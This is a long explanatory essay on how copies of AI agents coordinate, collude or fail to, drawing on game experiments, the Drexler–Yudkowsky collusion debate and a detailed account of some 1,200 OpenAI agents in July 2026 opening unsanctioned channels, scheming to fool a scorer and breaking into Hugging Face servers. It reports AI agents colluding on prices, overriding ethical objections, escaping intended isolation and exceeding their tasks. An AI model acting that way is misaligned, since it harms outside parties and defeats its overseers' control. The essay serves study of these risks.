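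Copies that think alike will make the same choice, but it may be a bad one. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. The team-trained Avalon-M1 agents didn't reason superrationally either. If they had expected the others to choose as they did, they would all have hunted the stag in the stag hunt, but by the end of training many chose the hare.

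### Ten agents and ten jobs

Superrationality can't help when the agents need to do different things. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two robots start between two charging bays that can each serve only one robot. Neither robot knows where the other is heading. If the robots are identical, they make the same decision at the same moment, so they always go to the same bay.

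The problem gets worse with more agents. Suppose ten agents each pick one of ten jobs without talking. If they pick at random, each agent has a 90% chance of passing over any particular job, so the chance that all ten pass it over is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The expected number of jobs that get done is therefore

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

If ten identical agents have to divide ten jobs, they all pick the same one and leave nine undone. If they are numbered from 1 to 10 and each takes the job with its own number, they cover all ten. When the agents need to make the same choice, such as where to meet, the agents without numbers succeed and those that choose by number fail.

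| How the agents choose | Jobs covered | Chance that all ten match |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.5 on average | 1 in a billion |
| Identically | 1 | Certain |
| By a shared rule, using their numbers | 10 | Zero |

More intelligence doesn't solve the problem of dividing up jobs. If the ten agents are identical, they will all have the same probability of choosing any given job. Their best strategy is then to choose each job with equal probability, which covers 6.5 jobs on average. To do better, they need something that differs between them, such as a different number for each agent.

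Real copies fall somewhere between the random agents and the identical ones, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. For example, in an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and give it any name, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop".

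If two of those 30 agents, chosen at random, had needed to find each other by guessing the same name, they would have succeeded at least 35% of the time (18/30 × 17/29), even though the number of possible names is practically unlimited. The same habit makes agents do worse on the dividing problem. If each of ten agents had a 60% chance of picking the most obvious job and was equally likely to pick any of the others, they would cover only about 4.3 jobs on average, fewer than if they had picked at random.

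Agents can still make the same choices when they are able to talk to each other. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half decided to build either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own code into a runnable program. They could have shared what they learned, but agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

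### How copies do in games without messages

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves, without messages, and told each copy that the other player was running the same model. A score of 0 meant that the pair did as well as the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction for players who choose independently. A score of 1 was the best possible joint result, and −1 was the worst.

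Many models did well when the copies benefited from choosing the same action. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on a stag hunt and on a game about contributing to a shared fund. When the two copies had to choose different actions, it scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Several other small models did just as badly. Copies of one model deadlocked in the dining philosophers problem because of the same weakness.

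The two strongest models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well even when two copies had to choose differently. Cleverness alone can't explain this, because two agents in exactly the same position choosing between two options can't end up with different ones more than half the time. The copies must have used some difference between them. Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies as having no index to break the tie, but queried one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which may have been enough.

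Larger groups did worse. In games with four to six copies split into two teams, most models fell below the equilibrium score in several types of game. With three possible actions instead of two, nearly all of them fell below it in nearly every type. But Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini and GPT out of these games because of the cost, so the results provide little evidence about large groups of strong models.

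Predicting a copy's choice doesn't guarantee a match, even when both agents want one. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested agents that tried to forecast what an identical partner would do. If two targets are equally obvious, an agent can predict only that its partner faces the same tie, so the two can still choose different targets. The paper instead has agents work out who does what from the current situation, which breaks the tie without prediction.

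Extra rounds don't necessarily help either. In *LoopBench* (2025), agents in a ring repeatedly pick one of two colours, each trying to differ from its neighbours. If they all start with the same colour and follow the same fixed rule, they all switch at once, clash again and keep switching forever. *LoopBench* gives each agent a record of earlier rounds and lets it write private notes, so it can notice the loop, but it still has to break out at a different time from the others.

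Agents on a real job usually have separate usernames, machines or starting times. They can often use one of these differences to put themselves in order, then divide the work by a simple rule. Their trouble with dividing work is therefore easier to fix than the conflicting interests that can hold back a group of people.

### Copies and people on the same questions

Most of these experiments have no human players. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people at matching a partner's answer, using data that earlier researchers had collected from around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the instructions, people simply picked an answer, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to give the same answer as a partner.

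People manage this by looking for focal points, options that stand out to everyone. For example, when asked to choose the same number from 1 to 100, they often pick 1, 50 or 100. Aharon and colleagues measured success as the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. The same calculation gave 35% for the branch names.

In the main comparison, seven open models from three families agreed with one another more often than people did when both groups were told just to pick an answer. That lead narrowed when both were trying to match. The models then did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. The models seem to agree largely because they default to the same answers, whereas people can coordinate deliberately when they need to.

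The models did worst where the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help and sometimes made their performance worse. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose whichever option came first in a shuffled list.

Models from the same family matched each other substantially more often than a mixture of models did, which is the best evidence here that similarity helps with matching. It doesn't show that copies always match each other more often than people do, because the main analysis compared people with a mixture of models.

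### Keeping prices high

Sellers who want to keep prices up face a matching problem, and solving it harms everyone else. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Any seller can take customers from the others by charging slightly less, so competition should push the price down towards what the product costs them.

Anthropic ran games in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded, using a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

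The agents had separate goals and still cooperated, so copies don't need to share values in Dai's sense to collude. But Anthropic didn't report the same game with people or with a mixture of models, so we can't tell how much of the collusion came from the agents being alike. A public price list gives any seller something to match. The identical costs also helped, since no agent had a reason to prefer a lower price than the other agents did.

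### Can designers keep AI systems from colluding?

If AI systems collude easily, using them to check one another is pointless. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that this worry has led people to neglect a promising approach to safety. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler restates an earlier argument that people could get trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems without trusting any one of them. Whether the systems collude depends on how people set them up:

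| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals |
| Any two can communicate freely | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| They decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
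| They all know that these conditions hold | They don't know enough about their situation |

Drexler thinks the conditions on the right are practical and often useful anyway. Several different systems could propose answers while others, with different training and opposing goals, look for mistakes. A single honest critic could expose a misleading answer. Each system would receive only the information it needs for its task and answer each question without remembering the last one.

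Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, replied to an earlier version of this argument. Suppose there are 20 systems, each much smarter than the people running them, and all 20 would gain by cooperating. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect people to design a situation that makes them betray each other. Each system could predict how the others think and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. They might also find a strategy that no human had considered.

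Drexler answered that this didn't address the proposal, and that rejecting a promising approach requires "something like a theorem, not handwaving about generic 'smart entities'". Drexler has to show only that some arrangement of AI systems won't collude, while his critic has to rule out every arrangement that might be useful.

Yudkowsky was willing to accept that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how those systems could stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replied that they could excel at limited tasks such as engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build strong physical defences before anyone had a more dangerous system.

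The main disagreement is whether very intelligent systems could predict one another well enough to cooperate despite different training and little contact. Experiments on current models can't settle that, but they support part of Drexler's list of conditions, since similar models match more often and a private channel let sellers agree on explicit prices. Copies of one model are a harder case because they already meet the similarity condition and may all respond the same way to the same temptation. Drexler thinks some safeguards could work even on copies. Limits on communication would stop them from coordinating where they need new shared knowledge, and without a shared clock they couldn't time their actions together. Auditors could also restart offline copies from saved checkpoints and probe how they behave in other situations, which would make some deceptions riskier. Still, Drexler would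 treat several copies as one source of information for some purposes and give many roles, such as criticising another system's proposals, to systems that are not copies.

### Different contexts, models and instructions

Copies of one model start out identical, but each agent reads different files and messages as it works, and these change what it does next. Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly outside its experiments, because their contexts will differ and they won't all run the same model. It still expects agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

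Copies of a model have more trouble predicting each other when their contexts differ. The pairs in *CooperBench* ran the same model on different tasks, and wrong beliefs about the partner were the most common cause of failure in the runs that researchers read by hand. Even small differences in context may cause this problem. If GPT-oss-120B picks the first option on a list, two copies that see the list in a different order will pick different options. Copies can keep some of their advantage despite such differences, as in the July 2026 incident, when agents understood terse messages from fellow agents. Different contexts also help agents divide work, because they give agents a reason to choose differently.

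Using different models weakens matching, though a shared instruction can restore much of it. Aharon and colleagues told their mixed group to choose whichever option was most culturally relevant to people, and the group then matched at least as well as people did. Telling the models to choose what would stand out most to people had little effect. Using several models is therefore a weak protection against collusion if they can all receive the same well-chosen instruction or agree on one.

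Instructions also largely determine whether copies work together or against each other. The three Anthropic agents that sabotaged one another over which language to move a program into were all running the same model. Only one language could replace the original, whereas the pricing agents could all gain from high prices even though they had separate goals. The copies in Dai's imagined company avoid such fights because they all serve the same person. Copies that work for different people could still fight, and whether they cooperate will depend on whether their instructions give them something to gain from it.

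## Do coordination failures limit the harm a group of agents can do?

The argument that coordination failures limit harm assumes that harmful tasks need close teamwork. Whether they do depends on how the members' contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three patterns. Under summation, contributions add up, as in the tug-of-war. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the result, as in the minimum-effort game. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines the result, as in the search for security flaws.

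Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied a harsher version of the chain, in which mistakes multiply. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Leaving out equipment, Kremer's formula for a product that requires n tasks is:

expected output = full output × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. A worker with a q of 0.9 might do the task perfectly nine times in ten and ruin the product the tenth time. Extra workers can't make up for poor ones, just as a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

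Suppose a harmful plan has ten parts, and each of ten agents has a 90% chance of completing its part. If the plan needs all ten parts, its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Now suppose each agent has only a 10% chance of success, but one success is enough. The plan fails only if all ten agents fail, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The second group is more likely to succeed even though its agents are much less reliable.

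These figures assume that each agent succeeds or fails independently of the others. Kremer makes the same assumption about workers' mistakes, but it is doubtful for copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. The last column below shows the opposite extreme, where all ten agents succeed or fail together.

| What the plan needs | Each agent's chance | Result if agents are independent | Result if all succeed or fail together |
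|---|---|---|---|
| Ten successes out of ten | 90% | Works 35% of the time | Works 90% of the time |
| At least one success | 10% | Works 65% of the time | Works 10% of the time |
| As many successes as possible | 10% | One success on average | One success on average |

Similarity between agents therefore helps with chains and hurts searches. Real copies will fall somewhere between the two columns.

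The calculation so far counts only the agents' own mistakes, but coordination failures can also break a chain. Ten agents working in sequence make nine handovers. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time, the plan's chance of success drops from 35% to 22%. A search in which no agent relies on another has no handovers that could fail. The argument that coordination failures limit harm is therefore reasonable for long chains but barely applies to such searches.

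Even for chains, the limit is much weaker if agents can retry failed steps or are more reliable. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a mistake before anyone wastes more effort on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the work was acceptable. If each of the ten agents could notice a failure and try once more with the same odds, its chance of success would rise from 90% to 99%. The whole plan's chance would rise from 35% to 90%. Agents that were 99% reliable on the first try would do equally well. But a covert group may not get a second try, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

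Defenders can face a harder coordination problem than attackers. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's three cases to computer security, comparing a system to a city wall. If the wall is only as good as its lowest point, adding builders tends to make the city less safe, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work burdensome and does little of it. Attackers of the same wall face a best-shot problem, since only one of them has to find the low point.

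On best-shot tasks, where one success is enough, each person in a group can leave the effort to someone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people free ride most under this rule and least under the weakest-link rule. Agents may not free ride, in which case human experience could lead us to underestimate them on such tasks.

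### Forty-five agents look for security flaws

The agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws hardly depended on one another. Anthropic gave all 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different sections of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents used about 310,000, so coordination looks three times as efficient.

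Much of this advantage came from the group's freedom to search anywhere, while the independent agents had to focus on each project's core code. Roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core. Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw within the core code. The group may still have been somewhat ahead, since dividing all its tokens by its roughly 133 core findings gives about 200,000 per flaw. But the independent agents found only 21 flaws, too few to establish a difference of that size.

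The group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, and 254 that they missed. It concentrated on places where flaws seemed easy to find, built its own tools, and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. This might be a benefit of working together, but a single agent free to choose its targets could also have chosen the easy ones. To separate the effect of working together from that of choosing targets freely, Anthropic would have needed a third condition in which 45 agents could search anywhere but had no forum.

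The experiment therefore doesn't show a large gain from coordination. This weakens the argument that coordination failures limit harm, because a group that gains little from coordinating has little to lose when coordination fails. If those 45 agents had ignored one another, they would probably still have found many flaws. The model seems to have mattered a lot, as a coordinating group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

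Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated groups will eventually beat uncoordinated search. Some evidence supports this on tasks that go beyond finding flaws. In security exercises described in *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), a coordinated team outscored a single agent. The exercises had no live defenders, so the result may overstate what a team could do in a real attack.

### Who coordinated the 2025 espionage campaign?

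The steps of a real intrusion usually depend on each other, so coordination failures should hinder an intrusion more than they hinder a search. The best-documented case is the cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

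Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets, built the software framework that ran the attacks, and approved the most important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimates a person had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

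People supplied only part of the coordination. Claude split up the work for its subagents, and the framework tracked progress and combined the results. Claude also wrote detailed records so that an operator could resume an interrupted attack or hand it to someone else. Because the subagents worked on self-contained pieces, they had fewer opportunities for the misunderstandings seen in pairs of coding agents.

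Claude still often overstated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. These were individual errors, not coordination failures, but in an unsupervised chain they could have made every later step fail, so the operators had to check the results. Kim and colleagues found that central checking also helped authorised teams, where an orchestrator reduced error amplification. Anthropic considers the fabricated results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

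The campaign also combined two of the task structures. Each intrusion was a chain, but the operators did not need every intrusion to work. If each had a 10% chance of success, 30 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker with many possible targets can therefore tolerate a method that usually fails.

Coordination failures are a small obstacle for people who misuse agents, because these people can divide the work in advance, check it at a few points and abandon the targets that go badly. The argument that coordination failures limit harm is stronger for agents acting without human help, which would have to do all this themselves.

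### When the objections get lost

Coordination failures can also interfere with a group's safeguards, whereas the argument that they limit harm assumes they interfere with the harmful part of its work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks where the most profitable solution was unethical.

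Ten of the tasks were set in a simulated consultancy, and each was based on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans, and according to its data, poorer and minority customers were the most profitable because they often paid late fees and refinanced. The team's agents had roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern, and they emailed one another until one of them wrote the proposal. A single agent doing the same job received the list of roles and had to imagine the team's discussion before writing the proposal.

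In the other two tasks, which involved software, a project manager split the work among coding agents, which approved each other's code. One team built a news recommender whose most popular articles were often false. The other designed a policy for choosing which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating fewer patients saved money but missed more cases.

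Each solution received a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. For the consultancy, language models graded the proposals, judging ethics by a rubric adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published principles for the model's behaviour. The software scores came from measured results, such as the share of false articles recommended. This table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents:

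| Setting | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Shen and colleagues report that in the bank loan setting, a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, because it declined to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a financial health programme. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It suggested finding customers through low-income postal areas, steering them towards refinancing, and preparing paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators.

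Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the consultancy gap. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing who had written them also judged the teams' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. The raters were not ethics experts, and only one person rated each proposal, so their ratings are only a rough check on the automatic grading.

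Two things seem to have gone wrong inside the teams. First, dividing the work hid the ethical problem from agents with narrow jobs. An agent making financial projections had no reason to think about who would pay the fees, whereas an agent working alone saw the whole request. Second, objections did not reach the final proposal. When some agents raised concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. Drexler lists "one refusal ruins it" among the conditions that make collusion harder, but these teams did not meet that condition because the willing agents could proceed without the unwilling ones.

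An ordinary coordination failure can make the outcome worse, as it did when a team of agents built a news recommender. One agent wrote documentation stating that the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. Neither noticed the contradiction. False articles made up 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent, and the team's list attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. The failure removed the intended limit on misinformation but did not stop the program from running.

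These results do not hold for every model. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task but stayed the same for the news recommender. Sonnet 4 had large gaps like Opus 4.1's, while the two OpenAI models had no consistent gap. GPT-5 mini's results fit the limit argument: its agents often failed to send emails or formatted them wrongly, and its teams often did worse at business than a single agent. Better models are unlikely to repeat such basic failures, so these failures offer little lasting protection.

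Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different reporting lines. The arrangement made little difference to the scores, and the number of agents with instructions to ignore ethics mattered more. The study shows how a group can act without the scruples its members have individually, but it provides no evidence that agents would form a harmful plan of their own, because all these teams were doing a job that someone had given them.

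### Starting an unauthorised deployment and keeping it going

For agents acting on their own, the most direct assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning, and received private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

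METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small unauthorized deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

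One possible reason for the difference is that starting a deployment may take only one success among many attempts, whereas keeping it secret requires every agent to avoid exposure every day. If ten agents each had a 99% chance of going unnoticed on any given day, and exposing one exposed them all, the group would stay hidden for 30 days only about 5% of the time.

METR's findings about skill suggest a different reason why groups of agents were limited. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting how an adversary would act. A single agent would have those weaknesses too. METR's conclusion therefore supports the claim that groups of agents were limited in early 2026, but it doesn't show that coordination failures limited them.

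The limits METR found may not last long. It expected agents to be able to run substantially more robust deployments within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The pilot also had weaknesses as an audit. Companies could withdraw without any announcement and could have their private information removed from the published text. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected some of its judgements, but stands by its conclusions.

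### Misbehaving together without a plan

A group of agents can do damage without coordinating if its members all misbehave at once. Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, thinks developers underestimate this risk. Anderson is concerned about agents that misbehave only in certain situations, such as when they are strongly driven to get a reward they can't earn honestly, rather than the system in classic accounts of dangerous AI, which secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. When one copy of an agent misbehaves, other copies in the same situation are likely to do so too.

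He describes two ways this could happen. Agents could influence each other, with one passing on a bad idea or pointing to its own behaviour as a justification. Or something in a shared environment could affect them all separately. Many of a company's agents might work in the same code repository or visit the same website, and text there could set off the same bad behaviour in each of them, even if they exchanged no messages and had no common plan.

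Correlation between agents can make the worst case larger even if the average stays the same. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving on any given day. If the agents are independent, an average of one misbehaves per day, and five or more misbehave on the same day less than 1% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, no agent misbehaves on an average of 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 misbehave on the remaining day. Safeguards built to catch one misbehaving agent at a time could appear to work very well for years before that day.

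The similarity between copies extends well beyond branch names. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". But choosing the same title is weak evidence that agents would misbehave in the same way, particularly if their contexts are more varied.

Anderson acknowledges that one study of bad ideas spreading between agents found the risk easy to reduce with current models, although he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. He also considers correlated failures less dangerous than deliberate coordination. But correlated failures would undermine a common type of safety argument, which relies on evidence that current models have no lasting hidden goals. A model could pass every test for such goals and still go wrong in thousands of copies at once. Anderson therefore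 recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family, so that whatever affects the agents is less likely to affect the monitor.

How much coordination failures limit harm also depends on the kind of harm. If 1,000 agents each leak a file or disable a safeguard, the damage adds up even if they don't coordinate. But if the harm requires ten different parts that fit together, 1,000 agents all doing the same thing will only produce many copies of one part. They would have to divide the work to get further. That can happen if agents that have separately begun to cheat find traces of one another's activity, as some of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents did in July 2026.

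## What happened when 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without permission?

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off virtual computer), and intended them to work alone without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

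The group repeatedly got in its own way and still broke into Hugging Face's servers, which is evidence against the idea that coordination failures limit harm. Coordination didn't make the group easy to detect either, since its messages sat on one of OpenAI's own services for eleven days before other signs led the company to them.

Much of what is known comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information. The material was far too much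 for three people to read, so the investigators used AI agents, which did most of the reading and made a number of mistakes.

### From a request for help to an attack

The agents that caused the trouble mostly had tasks they couldn't solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some are probably impossible because the weakness the agent must use doesn't lead to a solution. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

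On July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were installing software from the same internal store, Artifactory, so it left a short request for ideas there. Others found it and replied. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Many were so terse that an outsider could hardly follow them, but agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents had enough shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents ran a single internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

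OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It believes the agents learned to improvise their own channels as a side effect of training with an official collaboration tool. Anderson had worried that training for teamwork could make agents go along with others when they shouldn't, and this looks like an example.

Within hours, the group found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag and fail any agent that cheated. They spent most of the next two days on large projects to fool the scorer.

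The attack on Hugging Face grew out of those projects. Agents were looking for material there that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. Early on July 11, the same agent read private files from a Hugging Face server and reported it on the board. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and by late afternoon one of them was running its own commands on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

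According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's clusters (a group of linked computers) and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI gives its public products. In a later test, the company's standard instructions and software reduced the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore better evidence of what a group of agents can do than of how often agents in ordinary use would try it.

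### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the board appeared, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent became the main coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

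No single agent ran the whole group, however. The main coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 but only about 5% by July 11, when other agents were directing the attack. Most messages weren't orders, either:

| Type of message | Number, July 7–13 |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as assignments, holds and vetoes | 3,810 |
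| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Explicit coordination made up only about 5% of the messages, though the counts are rough because software sorted the messages by keyword. The agents' reasons for joining the attack also suggest that the group didn't depend much on orders, because most of its members had the same goal. Among 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

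The group worked out its conventions by trial and error. On July 9, an agent set up a personal mailbox, a separate place on the board for messages to that agent, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long. It received its first message from another agent about five hours after that. Other agents then copied the idea, and by July 13 they had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

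Agents managed shared files and tools by naming an owner for each one. They also posted holds, which told others to wait, and vetoes, which blocked a proposed action. These rules sometimes worked well. One team had stored a modified program that only its owner was supposed to replace. The program disappeared, and the owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the single-owner rule. It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the program when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

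Any agent could post on the board under another's name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted under the wrong one, and set off an action by mistake. Within about an hour, agents began to use digital signatures, which let a reader check that a message comes from whoever first claimed the name on it. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures only helped if agents checked them, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without doing so.

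Agents also risked their own tasks for the group. Some experiments could crash an agent's sandbox or destroy the program it was supposed to attack, leaving it unable to finish. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed, then tried to delay by two hours. It apparently decided to go ahead after another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the results could save hundreds of others. In a different experiment, a volunteer tried to force its sandbox to reset and never came back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

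Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free riding among the agents, whereas people in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments did free ride. A few agents traded favours explicitly, but most shared what they found without asking for anything in return.

Ethical objections had much less influence on the group. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most of them carried on. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Objections occasionally worked. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. But no veto stopped the whole attack. Agents that found it unethical could refuse to take part, and the others continued without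 them, much as the willing agents did in Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancy.

### Where coordination broke down

Many of the group's failures resembled those seen when agents write software together. The main coordinator complained about duplicated effort. The group also had two message boards at first, because the agent that founded the main one didn't know that other agents had started another about five hours earlier.

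The veto system depended on agents giving each other time to respond. One agent proposed a risky action and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it, but gave the others only about 40 seconds. None answered in time, so it went ahead.

Holds also failed. One agent found that someone had overwritten shared code despite its hold, so a job waiting to run would use the wrong code. The agent rushed to change the code back and posted a veto. During the attack on Hugging Face, another agent complained that a peer's programs were writing to a shared location every few minutes and blocking its work. The peer had ignored its requests to pause.

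Some mistakes spread because agents acted on each other's reports. To learn about the scorer, agents set up alerts that would go off when it ran. Several set off their own alerts by accident and apologised for the confusion. Others tried to predict when their sandboxes would reset. After two large waves of resets, one agent thought it saw a regular interval and persuaded others to speed up their plans before the next wave, which came much later than it had predicted.

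In *CooperBench*, a single overwritten function could ruin the joint result. The July group could tolerate many more such mistakes, because hundreds of agents worked in parallel and a failed attempt rarely ruined the others' work.

### A check that did not exist

The group's most consequential mistake was misunderstanding the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether an agent had the right flag, so agents could have passed by submitting the flag they had worked out in the first hours. OpenAI says that nothing they did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, improved their scores.

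The mistake was hard to discover from inside the test. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't submit the flag and then report what had happened. The group tried to get around this by recruiting agents to submit and arranging for information about the scoring to reach the board after their runs ended. By July 11, this had revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

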